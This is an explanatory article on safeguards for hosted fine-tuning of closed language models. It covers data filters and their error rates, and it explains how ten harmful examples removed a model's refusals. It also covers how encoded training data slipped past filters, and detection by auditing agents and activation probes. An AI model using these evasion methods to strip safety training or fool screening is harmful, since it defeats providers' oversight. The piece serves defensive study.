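# Safeguards for hosted fine-tuning services

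## How hosted fine-tuning works and why it needs safeguards

A hosted fine-tuning service trains a language model further on a customer's data, using the provider's machines, and usually serves the customized model back to that customer. A closed model is one whose developer does not release its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. When the model is closed, the customer never receives the weights and can use the customized model only by sending it prompts over the internet. The *base model* is the model as the provider offers it, and the *tuned model* is the result of the customer's training job.

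Customers fine-tune a model when prompting isn't enough. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists the usual reasons: a customer can train on more examples than fit into one request, send shorter and cheaper prompts afterwards, and get a small model to excel at one narrow task. But developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals depend on the same weights that fine-tuning changes. A customer can therefore end up with a model that does the narrow task well but refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original.

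### What training changes

The most common method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Microsoft's guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* uses the example of a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. One training example pairs a question about the largest planet with an answer that names Jupiter and adds that the user might have heard of it.

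Each example *i* has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training starts from the base model's weights θ and looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, gives the customer's answer to the customer's prompt. A smaller sum means a closer match to the training data. The formula has no term for refusals, so if training on the data happens to make the model refuse less, nothing counteracts that unless the provider adds a safeguard.

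Δθ does not have to change every weight. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model fixed and trains an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. LoRA builds the adapter from pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair has the same shape as the large matrix it adjusts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536. LoRA makes training cheaper and lets a provider attach many customers' adapters to one copy of the base model.

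Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A customer might supply two summaries of a meeting and mark the one that opens with the decisions as better. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from these comparisons. Microsoft notes that DPO needs no separate model to score the answers.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying supplied ones, a customer-defined *grader* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains. For example, the model writes a database query and the grader runs it to check whether it returns the right rows. Google Cloud scores answers between −1 and 1 and lets a customer combine up to 16 weighted scoring functions. It says a typical dataset has dozens to a few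 hundred prompts, compared with hundreds to thousands of examples for the other two methods. A safety reviewer has different material to inspect, because a bad incentive would be in the scoring rule and might not appear in any training example.

### One job from account to monitoring

Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts replies to claimants in its house style. It first opens an account with a provider. On Microsoft's service, it needs an Azure subscription and the right roles for its staff. Someone with the ordinary user role may train a model, but only an owner may deploy one. These roles mainly protect the insurer from its own staff. To guard against misuse by the insurer itself, the provider can at this stage control whom it admits, through identity checks, usage terms or access by invitation.

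The customer next uploads a file in which each line holds one example conversation. Microsoft automatically checks the file's format, text encoding and size (under 512 MB), and will not run a job with fewer than 10 examples. These checks don't cover what the examples contain. A content safeguard can work in two ways. Per-example screening judges each example separately, while effect-based screening judges the data by their actual or predicted effect on the model's safety.

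The insurer then picks a base model, a method and three settings: the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples behind each weight update (batch size) and the size of the updates (learning rate). A provider can fix or cap these settings. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, OpenAI let customers choose only the number of epochs. Microsoft now lets customers choose all three. The provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data.

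Training takes minutes to hours. After each epoch, Microsoft saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that stage, and the insurer can watch the loss and accuracy curves. Both measure how well the model reproduces the insurer's example answers, so the model could stop refusing harmful requests while all the curves improve, and someone would have to send harmful prompts to a checkpoint to notice.

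The *pre-serving test* is the provider's safety test of a tuned model before the customer may use it. It is easy to confuse with the evaluation that customers run themselves. OpenAI's outline of a job ends with the customer evaluating the results, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* scores the tuned model for fluency, but a fluent model may still comply with harmful requests. Microsoft runs its own safety evaluations, and when a customer pauses a job, the checkpoint can be deployed only after those evaluations finish.

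Once the insurer deploys the model, every prompt and answer passes through the provider's machines. The provider can check both with a separate model, called a *serving-time classifier*. It can also monitor use over weeks for patterns that no single request would reveal, and suspend a deployment or close an account. The provider has almost complete control at this stage. Microsoft, for example, already deletes any tuned deployment that goes 15 days without a request, simply as routine cleanup.

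None of these steps looks sufficient on its own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after tuning. In its experiments, a defense from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. This supports using safeguards throughout the job, but the experiments used open models rather than a commercial service, so they don't show how well any vendor's combination performs.

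### The ten-example result

Qi and colleagues published their paper in October 2023, shortly after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using OpenAI's ordinary service, they trained the model on 10 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and kept it separate from the training examples. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. Before training, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst score. This rose to 88.8% after training on 10 examples and 91.8% after training on 100. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone may download its weights), went from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.0% with 100. OpenAI's safeguards at the time did not stop the fine-tuning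 jobs. The researchers reported their results to the company before publishing them.

Ten examples cannot teach a model 11 categories of misconduct. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief, offers the explanation that the training added no new harmful behavior but removed the guardrails from behavior the model had already learned. That fits the small number of examples, and it also explains the contrast with Microsoft's guidance, which warns customers that 10 examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. The warning may well be right about teaching a house style, but removing refusals turned out to be far easier, even though developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train them.

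The exact percentages date from 2023. An automated judge scored the answers, and the models tested have long since been surpassed. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The percentages also measure how willing the models were to answer more than how dangerous the answers were. A model that no longer refuses can reveal only what it knows, so the same failure matters more in a more capable base model.

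### Who submits the job

One kind of customer wants a harmful model. Qi and colleagues assume that this customer can carefully write the training data but must accept the vendor's training procedure and never sees the weights. Li and colleagues describe a similar customer, who uploads data and observes outputs. Any safeguard aimed at this customer has to work even if the customer studies it and adapts.

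Other customers make a model less safe by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into an educational chatbot for high-school students. The company relies on the base model's refusals and takes no precautions of its own, but the training weakens those refusals without any visible sign. Even harmless data can have this effect. In these cases the provider and the customer both want the model to stay safe, so testing the tuned model and telling the customer if its refusals have weakened is more useful than rejecting the upload.

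Some honest customers have data that look alarming or that they have good reason to keep private. A team building a hate-speech filter has to train on hate speech, and a hospital's examples may contain patient records. Providers want these customers. OpenAI's guide lists training on "proprietary or sensitive data" among the benefits of tuning, and AWS promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that proprietary data never leave Amazon's governed environment. But providers have to inspect training data to moderate them, and Qi and colleagues point out that this raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

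Two numbers describe how well a safeguard works. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items or jobs that it catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Even a low false-positive rate can matter a lot, because most customers are presumably honest. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate would catch 9 malicious jobs and flag about 200 honest ones. The provider would then have to review about 209 jobs or turn away about 200 paying customers.

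### What the host keeps

The Stanford HAI brief concluded from the 2023 result that closed models that customers can tune are much closer in risk to open models than the label "closed" suggests. The evidence supports this as far as the training itself is concerned. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals as easily as Llama-2 did, and it lost more of them in the 10-example test.

The comparison leaves out the control a host keeps over training and use. Unlike a developer that publishes weights, the host of a closed model can see the training data, monitor or stop the training run, and see the requests that users later send to the tuned model. It can also withdraw the model months after the job has finished. A company that hosts tuning for open-weight models is in a weaker position, since a customer it rejects can download the same model and train it elsewhere. A host's controls help only if it uses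 them well, and the 10-example job went through in 2023 even though OpenAI had all of them.

### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended this restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027.

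Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model tuned just before the January cutoff will run for little more than a week, unless its owner can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline or guide for ending the service. It did say that it was retiring a batch of older models in April 2026 to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model, but that statement doesn't cover tuning.

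Microsoft, Google and Amazon still offer tuning of closed models, but their lists of supported models change quickly, so customers should check the date on any list.

| Host | Closed language models | Methods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Supervised; preference tuning for GPT-4o only | Training extended for current customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised, preference | Doubtful after 14 October 2026 |
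| Microsoft | o4-mini | Reinforcement | On the May 2026 list |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Restricted access |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Supervised | In Google's own examples, July 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Supervised, reinforcement | On the July 2026 list for supervised tuning |
| Amazon | Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro, Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | On the July 2026 list |

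Microsoft's rows in the table need the most careful reading. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could continue training those two models. The table marks the three GPT-4.1 models as doubtful because the retirement schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026 showed them leaving Azure on 14 October. In May, GPT-5 moved from a private preview to what Microsoft calls "gated GA", a general release with restricted access.

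Google offers all three training methods for Gemini, and its instructions for supervised tuning use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model. The evidence that its other models can be tuned is weaker. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), an aggregator's summary from June, also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 Pro and Flash series. A customer who runs tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on Google's developer forum, in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, that Google had scheduled that model to shut down on 17 October 2026, so it may no longer be available.

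Amazon's entries come from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which also lists open-weight Llama models. The only Anthropic model it lists, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024. OpenAI's tunable models also lag behind its latest. Its guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new work, but the newest models it lists for tuning are from the GPT-4.1 family. Customers can therefore tune closed models, but mostly not the most capable ones, which somewhat limits the harm that a tuned model could do if it no longer refuses harmful requests.

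## Checking uploaded training examples one by one

Per-example screening is the most direct defense against jobs like the one Qi and colleagues ran in 2023, because their ten examples contained plenty for a filter to flag. Microsoft and OpenAI both run such a filter before training. It is difficult to set the filter to block openly harmful files while still admitting a customer who needs violent text to train a violence detector.

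### From file to verdict

The provider's software first splits the file into examples, and each example into instructions, user messages and answers. A classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) then scores every example for each kind of harm. The software counts the examples with scores above a threshold and accepts or rejects the job based on that count.

OpenAI's free moderation tool for developers illustrates the scoring step. The *Moderation* guide lists 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and the tool scores each from 0 to 1. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the tool flags only the first. Many customers run their files through this tool before uploading them. However, OpenAI describes the fine-tuning check only as an automated screening process, so customers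 can't tell whether it uses the same model or thresholds.

A threshold can be based on confidence or severity. OpenAI's score is the tool's confidence that the content belongs in a category, while Microsoft sets its limit by how harmful the content is. A textbook passage about a battle clearly depicts violence but isn't severe, so a severity threshold can let it through where a confidence threshold would flag it.

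A filter's results also depend on which part of each example it scores. Suppose a customer wants a model that recognizes threats, and each training example pairs a threatening message with the label "threat". A filter that scores the whole example would flag nearly every line, even though the file only teaches the model to write one-word labels. Scoring only the answers would flag none of them, but it would also miss answers that are harmful only in light of the prompt. The sensible design is to score each answer in the context of its prompt, which requires a better classifier than one that reacts to violent words.

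Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI warns that its tool can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. A customer who adds refusals to a dataset to keep the tuned model safe may therefore have more examples flagged.

At any threshold, per-example screening can also miss encoded content, and it provides no basis for flagging examples that look harmless individually but together weaken a model's refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), which presents an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs, reports that subtle safety damage from training with no malicious intent remains a challenge even for that agent.

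### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Google check

Microsoft introduced its data check in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. Microsoft employee AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for the check in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*: customers worried about accidentally removing the model's safety training, and Microsoft wanted to prevent people from deliberately adapting a powerful model for harm.

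The check covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, and what Microsoft calls "hate and fairness". According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job fails if the check finds content above a set severity level, and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds, even by creating a custom content filter. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way, and it doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation. The guide was written when GPT-4o was among Microsoft's most advanced tunable models, so some details may have changed.

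Microsoft's wording suggests that a single severe example could fail a job, but the guide doesn't state a number. For images, Microsoft has used a limit of 200 skipped examples, according to an error message that Hassan K (2025) posted in *Training file*, a question on the company's support forum.

OpenAI rejects a text file if it contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or if it attempts to create model outputs that violate them. A customer posted the standard message giving these grounds in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The customer can't tell from the message which ground applied or how many examples are too many.

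OpenAI screens reinforcement fine-tuning files when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads them. Large files take longer to screen, but once a file has passed, later jobs can use it without delay. The screening covers both the training set (up to 50,000 examples) and the test set (up to 1,000). These files contain prompts and reference values, so the filter can't check the answers that the training will reward.

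OpenAI treats images differently, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide. It removes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to tell humans from bots) and trains on the rest. If it has to remove too many, the job still fails. *Vision Finetuning failure* describes this happening to a customer with a set of Pokémon pictures.

That second rule matters for safety because removing flagged examples isn't enough when the filter misses some. If a customer submitted 100 openly harmful text examples and the filter removed 90, ten would remain, as many as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023. The 90 flags are also strong evidence about the whole file, which a provider would ignore if it only deleted the flagged lines.

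According to its documentation, Google Cloud gives a more informative report for supervised tuning jobs, listing the number of examples it dropped, the line numbers of some of them, and a reason for each. The reasons it names concern size and format, such as too many tokens (the word fragments that models process) or an invalid image. Harmful content isn't among them, but Google presents the list as incomplete, so it may still screen for it.

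### How many flags are too many

Any filter makes some mistakes, so the provider has to decide how many flags to tolerate. Suppose a filter has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and the provider rejects every file with 10 or more flags. An honest file of 1,000 examples will contain five false flags on average. If the filter's mistakes are independent of each other, the number of flags X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of rejection is

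P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁹ C(1000, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03

Suppose a service rejects any file with ten or more flagged examples, and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples. About 3% of honest customers who upload 1,000 examples would be rejected. With 50,000 examples, the same filter produces about 250 false flags, and practically every honest file is rejected. A fixed threshold also works badly for very small files. A file of ten harmful examples is rejected only if the filter catches all ten, which happens about 35% of the time at a 90% detection rate.

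The obvious alternative is to reject files in which, say, 1% of the examples are flagged. This rule almost never rejects an honest file of 50,000 examples, because the limit is 500 flags and such a file averages 250 false flags. But at a 90% detection rate, that gap of 250 flags lets through roughly 280 harmful examples, compared with about five in a file of 1,000. The rule also rejects an honest file of 100 examples if it gets a single false flag.

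A provider can do better by calculating a separate limit for each file size. The last column of this table gives the lowest limit that would reject fewer than 1% of files from honest users, again assuming a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| Harmless examples in file | Average false flags | Rejected under a 10-flag rule | Rejected under a 1% rule | Limit adjusted to file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
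| 10 | 0.05 | None | 5% | 2 flags |
| 100 | 0.5 | Almost none | 39% | 4 flags |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3% | 3% | 12 flags |
| 50,000 | 250 | Almost all | Almost none | About 290 flags |

With the adjusted limit, a ten-example file like the one from 2023 would almost certainly fail, and a file of 50,000 could pass with about 40 harmful examples instead of 280. Qi and colleagues trained on their ten harmful examples alone, so their result doesn't show whether 40 harmful examples among 50,000 harmless ones would do much damage.

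This calculation's weak point is its assumption that every customer faces the same false-positive rate. One customer's examples tend to resemble each other, so if the filter wrongly flags one, it will probably wrongly flag many. At a rate of 2%, a harmless file of 1,000 examples would contain 20 false flags on average and would fail the 10-flag rule more than 99% of the time. At 0.1%, it would almost never fail. An overall failure rate of 3% could therefore mean that most customers never notice the filter while a few can't train at all.

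User reports suggest a similar spread, though they are only anecdotes. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, OpenAI customer wguo6358 claimed that the filter wrongly flagged almost 80% of their photos of industrial settings. Another customer counted about 100 false flags in 22,000 images, or roughly 0.5%, and didn't consider that a big deal. Even the lower rate would be a problem under a fixed limit. If Microsoft's image filter made mistakes that often, a harmless file would reach the limit of 200 flagged images at about 44,000 images.

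A count is also less useful if it mixes safety flags with technical faults. Hassan K's message listed 1,062 skipped examples from a collection of engineering documents and equipment photos. Microsoft's software classed 889 as not images and 35 as too large. It skipped only 138 for their content, nearly all as supposed CAPTCHAs. Without the technical faults, the count would have stayed under the limit of 200.

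### How accurate the filters are

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives detection or false-positive rates in its guides to these checks. The closest published figures are for OpenAI's public moderation tool. For text, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve in each category. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful items but usually makes a larger share of the flags wrong. The area under the curve summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

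| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence | 0.725 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The tool does best on sexual content and noticeably worse on illicit advice and self-harm instructions. This is a problem for screening training examples, because dangerous instructions are what a model produces once it stops refusing. Some of the difference may come from the test data, since rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when the classifier recognizes them equally well.

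These scores can't be converted into the rates a provider needs, because each score covers all thresholds while a provider uses only one, and because precision depends heavily on how common harmful examples are. For example, a filter might detect 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones. More than 99% of its flags would be correct in a test set that is half harmful, but only about 15% would be correct in a training file with one harmful example per thousand.

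The figures are also older than the document. OpenAI published it in June 2026 but ran the evaluations for the model's release in September 2024, using public datasets available at the time. A filter could perform better or worse on real customer files in 2026. OpenAI says it intends to keep upgrading the model behind the tool, and that developers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate.

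A filter can correctly apply a rule that excludes harmless data, so the term "false positive" should be used carefully. In wguo6358's case, a forum member who appears to work for OpenAI looked up the rejected file and pointed to 12 examples. The customer then realized that there were human faces in the background. The filter had apparently done what OpenAI's policy required, though the photos were not dangerous. The same policy also rules out a simple classifier of happy and sad faces.

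The apparent employee defended the strict rule, arguing that even cartoon pictures of people could enable harmful uses. But in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* they also wished OpenAI had "better precision" in telling harmful datasets from safe ones. Better precision would help with misread images, but the customer with the happy and sad faces would still need a narrower policy.

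### Honest files that fail

Support forums contain many complaints about rejected training files, and most of the dated ones are from 2024 and 2025. These complaints are poor evidence of how often the filters make mistakes, because customers whose jobs succeed rarely post and outsiders can't inspect the files. They are more useful for showing what kinds of data get rejected and what happens to the customer afterwards.

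The most common complaint is that the fine-tuning check rejects files the public moderation tool has approved. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini reported getting no flags on the data at a threshold of 0.001, which is so strict that OpenAI's war-film frame would be flagged for self-harm. Customers describe the same problem in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*.

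Some of these pre-checks were less strict than they look. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, posted the script used to clean a dataset for Microsoft's service. The script defines a threshold of 0.001 but never applies it, so it removed only the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged by default. Cohen was also using OpenAI's tool to predict the result of Microsoft's check, and there is little reason to expect the two to agree. Some of the training data came from films and television, where violent language is common.

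The mismatch on OpenAI's own service is harder to explain. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer reported removing all 17 of the 900 examples that the public tool flagged, only to have the file rejected anyway. Another also reported that some examples the tool flagged had gone through training without difficulty. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's two filters use different models or settings, and customers can't reliably use the public tool to check a file before uploading it, although OpenAI's support staff recommended doing so.

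The customer who started that thread was an academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The data included crude language, which the researcher needed the model to understand. The filter also rejected a file made from SemEval 2018, a public research benchmark of short political statements from Twitter. Deleting the offending lines would have made the tuned model's results impossible to compare with earlier ones.

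Fine-tuning checks can also reject mental-health data. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a developer building a personal therapy assistant said the check refused the dataset, even though ChatGPT answered the same prompts well when given them one by one.

The clearest example of a filter rejecting data that a safety tool needs comes from an attempt to train a violence classifier. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a fine-tuning job that failed with 70 violence flags in the validation file, which holds the examples used to measure progress during training. The classifier needed those examples. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organization to modify the content filters around its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover the training check.

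Several customers also describe inconsistent results. The academic's task and the dataset in *Fine-tuning blocked* had both passed when the base model was GPT-3.5. Stricter screening for a more capable model would be reasonable, but a case in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* is more puzzling. A customer ran two jobs at the same time with identical training and validation data, except that one labeled the standing instructions "system" and the other "developer". One job finished and the other failed the safety check.

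After the CAPTCHA filter on Microsoft's service began rejecting ordinary images, Lin (2025) asked in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* whether the threshold had changed. A forum moderator replied that OpenAI had probably made the detection stricter, which suggests that even the people answering customers' questions had to guess.

### What a rejected customer can do

The most useful remedy would be to tell customers which lines failed and why. The apparent OpenAI employee in wguo6358's thread explained that the company had at first kept its image error messages vague to prevent abuse, since a detailed message could help a malicious customer learn what the filter catches. The employee was willing to look up the line numbers for an individual customer and was working on clearer messages. OpenAI's image guide now gives reasons such as "contains faces".

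Vague rejection messages can make it hard for honest customers to fix their datasets. In *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a customer resorted to testing entries one at a time to find which ones the filter rejected. Another, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before it passed. With so few examples left, the tuned model may have learned very little. Vague messages also give limited protection, because any customer who can keep submitting files learns something from each acceptance or rejection. A provider could limit repeated attempts and give line-by-line detail only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This would probably help honest customers a great deal while revealing little to people trying to evade the filter.

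Even a reason for rejecting examples is not very helpful if it covers too many possibilities. *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning* describes a customer who lost 1,730 of 9,443 examples, most of them reportedly photos of plants. OpenAI gave reasons ranging from pictures of children to inaccessible web addresses but no count for each, so the customer couldn't tell whether to dispute the filter's judgment or fix broken links.

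Appeals appear to be slow or unavailable. The developer of the therapy assistant found no appeal process. The academic received generic advice to review the data and delete problematic lines, then asked OpenAI to exempt the dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. A workable appeal would need a person to read the disputed examples. OpenAI itself advises users of its moderation tool to treat scores as signals, for example to send content to human reviewers, and warns against using them as automatic blocking decisions.

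Some customers need an exemption because their projects depend on the flagged material, so neither deleting it nor getting better error messages would help them. For images of people, the apparent OpenAI employee mentioned a "trust tier", for which the company reviews the use cases of large and small partners. Hassan K reported that speakers at Microsoft's Ignite conference had told customers to contact support if they needed checks disabled. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide doesn't list this option and only has instructions for removing images of people, faces and CAPTCHAs.

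Ayala's case shows why it is harder to grant an exemption for 70 violent passages in a data file than to allow the same organization weaker filters on a live model. Microsoft can restore a serving filter at any time, but training changes the model itself and may weaken refusals unrelated to the customer's task. A narrower exemption could cover one dataset and one stated purpose, provided the tuned model passes a safety test before the customer can use it.

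## Detecting encoded training data

The filters that check training files are classifiers trained on ordinary text that people have labeled harmful or harmless. They learn which words and phrasings go with each label. If a customer rewrites a harmful passage in a private code, the passage keeps its meaning but loses the patterns the classifier relies on. A model that learns the code during training can then understand text that the filter cannot. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that encoded harmful data could pass the checks on OpenAI's commercial service, and that the resulting GPT-4 model complied with encoded harmful requests.

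The filter worked on unencoded text. When the researchers submitted their harmful data without encoding it, the filter flagged 99% of the data and OpenAI rejected the fine-tuning job.

Lowering the filter's threshold doesn't solve the problem. Let f be the classifier's score and E(x) the encoded version of a text x. If the classifier picks up nothing of the meaning of encoded text, harmful and harmless passages get the same spread of scores, so at any threshold t

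P(f(E(x)) > t | x is harmful) = P(f(E(x)) > t | x is harmless)

If a classifier can't decode the text, its detection rate on encoded examples equals its false-positive rate. A threshold that catches 90% of encoded harmful examples also flags 90% of encoded harmless ones. Training the classifier on known codes would help with those codes, but a customer can invent a new one.

A provider can check whether the training text is unusual, whether a more capable model can decode it, and whether the tuned model's internal activity shows harmful content.

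### Unusual text

The usual measure of how strange a text looks to a language model is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the base model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Scrambled text scores far higher than ordinary prose. The check is cheap because the base model only has to process the file once.

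A rule against non-English text misses codes whose output reads like normal English. Halawi and colleagues make this point about one such code that they tested.

The check also flags many legitimate files. A drug company's data may contain thousands of lines like CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O, which is aspirin in a standard notation for molecules. Program code, rare languages, protein sequences and compressed log formats can look just as unusual. Customers with such data often have the best reasons to fine-tune, because the base model handles it badly.

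Comparing the tuned model's output with the base model's has a similar weakness. All fine-tuning changes a model's output, so a change alone is weak evidence of the customer's intent. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied a different threat, models tuned to leak secrets from their prompts, and showed that a leaking model's output statistics can stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

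### Why suspicious data aren't necessarily harmful

In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, suppose all 10 malicious jobs use a code and 3% of the honest jobs have unusual data for good reasons. Even a detector that recognized unusual text perfectly would flag about 310 jobs, and about 97% of them would be honest, because the honest files really are unusual.

For that reason, "suspicious" is a much weaker ground for rejection than "harmful", though it justifies a closer look. The provider can ask the customer what format the data use and check the answer with ordinary software. For example, it can parse the aspirin string with a chemistry program, or decompress a log file and run it through the normal content filter. If the customer can't explain the format, the provider has a better reason to hold the job, but it still hasn't shown that the file is harmful.

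Even a reviewer that tests the tuned model can misjudge specialized data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) included a protein dataset and a dataset in Kashmiri among their honest jobs, and their AI auditor gave both some high risk scores. It mistook the protein data for false medical information. The model tuned on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't particularly helpful or coherent. Harmless data can weaken refusals, so these failures aren't evidence that the customer meant harm.

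### Decoding with a capable model

A provider could give a language model part of the training file and ask it to work out the code. Halawi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4, which could not decode either of their two codes when given 25 examples of each.

A year later, Egler and colleagues had more success with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their auditor could inspect the training file, question the tuned model and run programs. It learned both codes from the training data, in one case after viewing three examples. It then asked the tuned model an encoded harmful question and decoded the answer. The decoded answer is much stronger evidence than unusual text, because the provider can read what the model has learned to do.

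The auditor had more trouble decoding the code that resembles ordinary English, because it had to keep track of longer passages. Its overall detection rate was 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, but that figure covers eight kinds of harmful job, only two of which used codes, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor can break a code.

A more capable model helps only if it doesn't refuse the task. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to engage with explicitly encoded content. A provider may therefore need a version of its best model with different safeguards to inspect the data. The provider also has to protect the auditor from instructions hidden in the customer's file.

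An easier way to detect encoded harmful content is to use the tuned model itself, since it can already decode the text. Halawi and colleagues had their tuned GPT-4 judge its own encoded answers, and it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, compared with 4.2% for the untuned GPT-4. A harmful verdict from the tuned model is useful evidence, but a harmless one proves very little, because the customer's training data could also have taught the model to give false verdicts.

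### Probes on the model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. To answer an encoded request, the tuned model has to represent what the request means, so a probe can look for harmful meaning in the activations even if none is visible in the text.

A linear probe has the form

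p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for the last token of the text x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ turns w·h(x) + b into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that harmful texts score near 1 and harmless texts near 0. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, h(x) has 8,192 entries, so training sets only 8,193 numbers, and the probe takes almost no compute to run.

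Halawi and colleagues proposed probes but couldn't test them, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's weights. A provider has the access it needs, but the base model can't read a new code before training, so its activations won't show what the training file means. The provider would have to run the training job first, then pass the file through the tuned model and check its activations before serving the model.

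### How well probes detected unfamiliar codes

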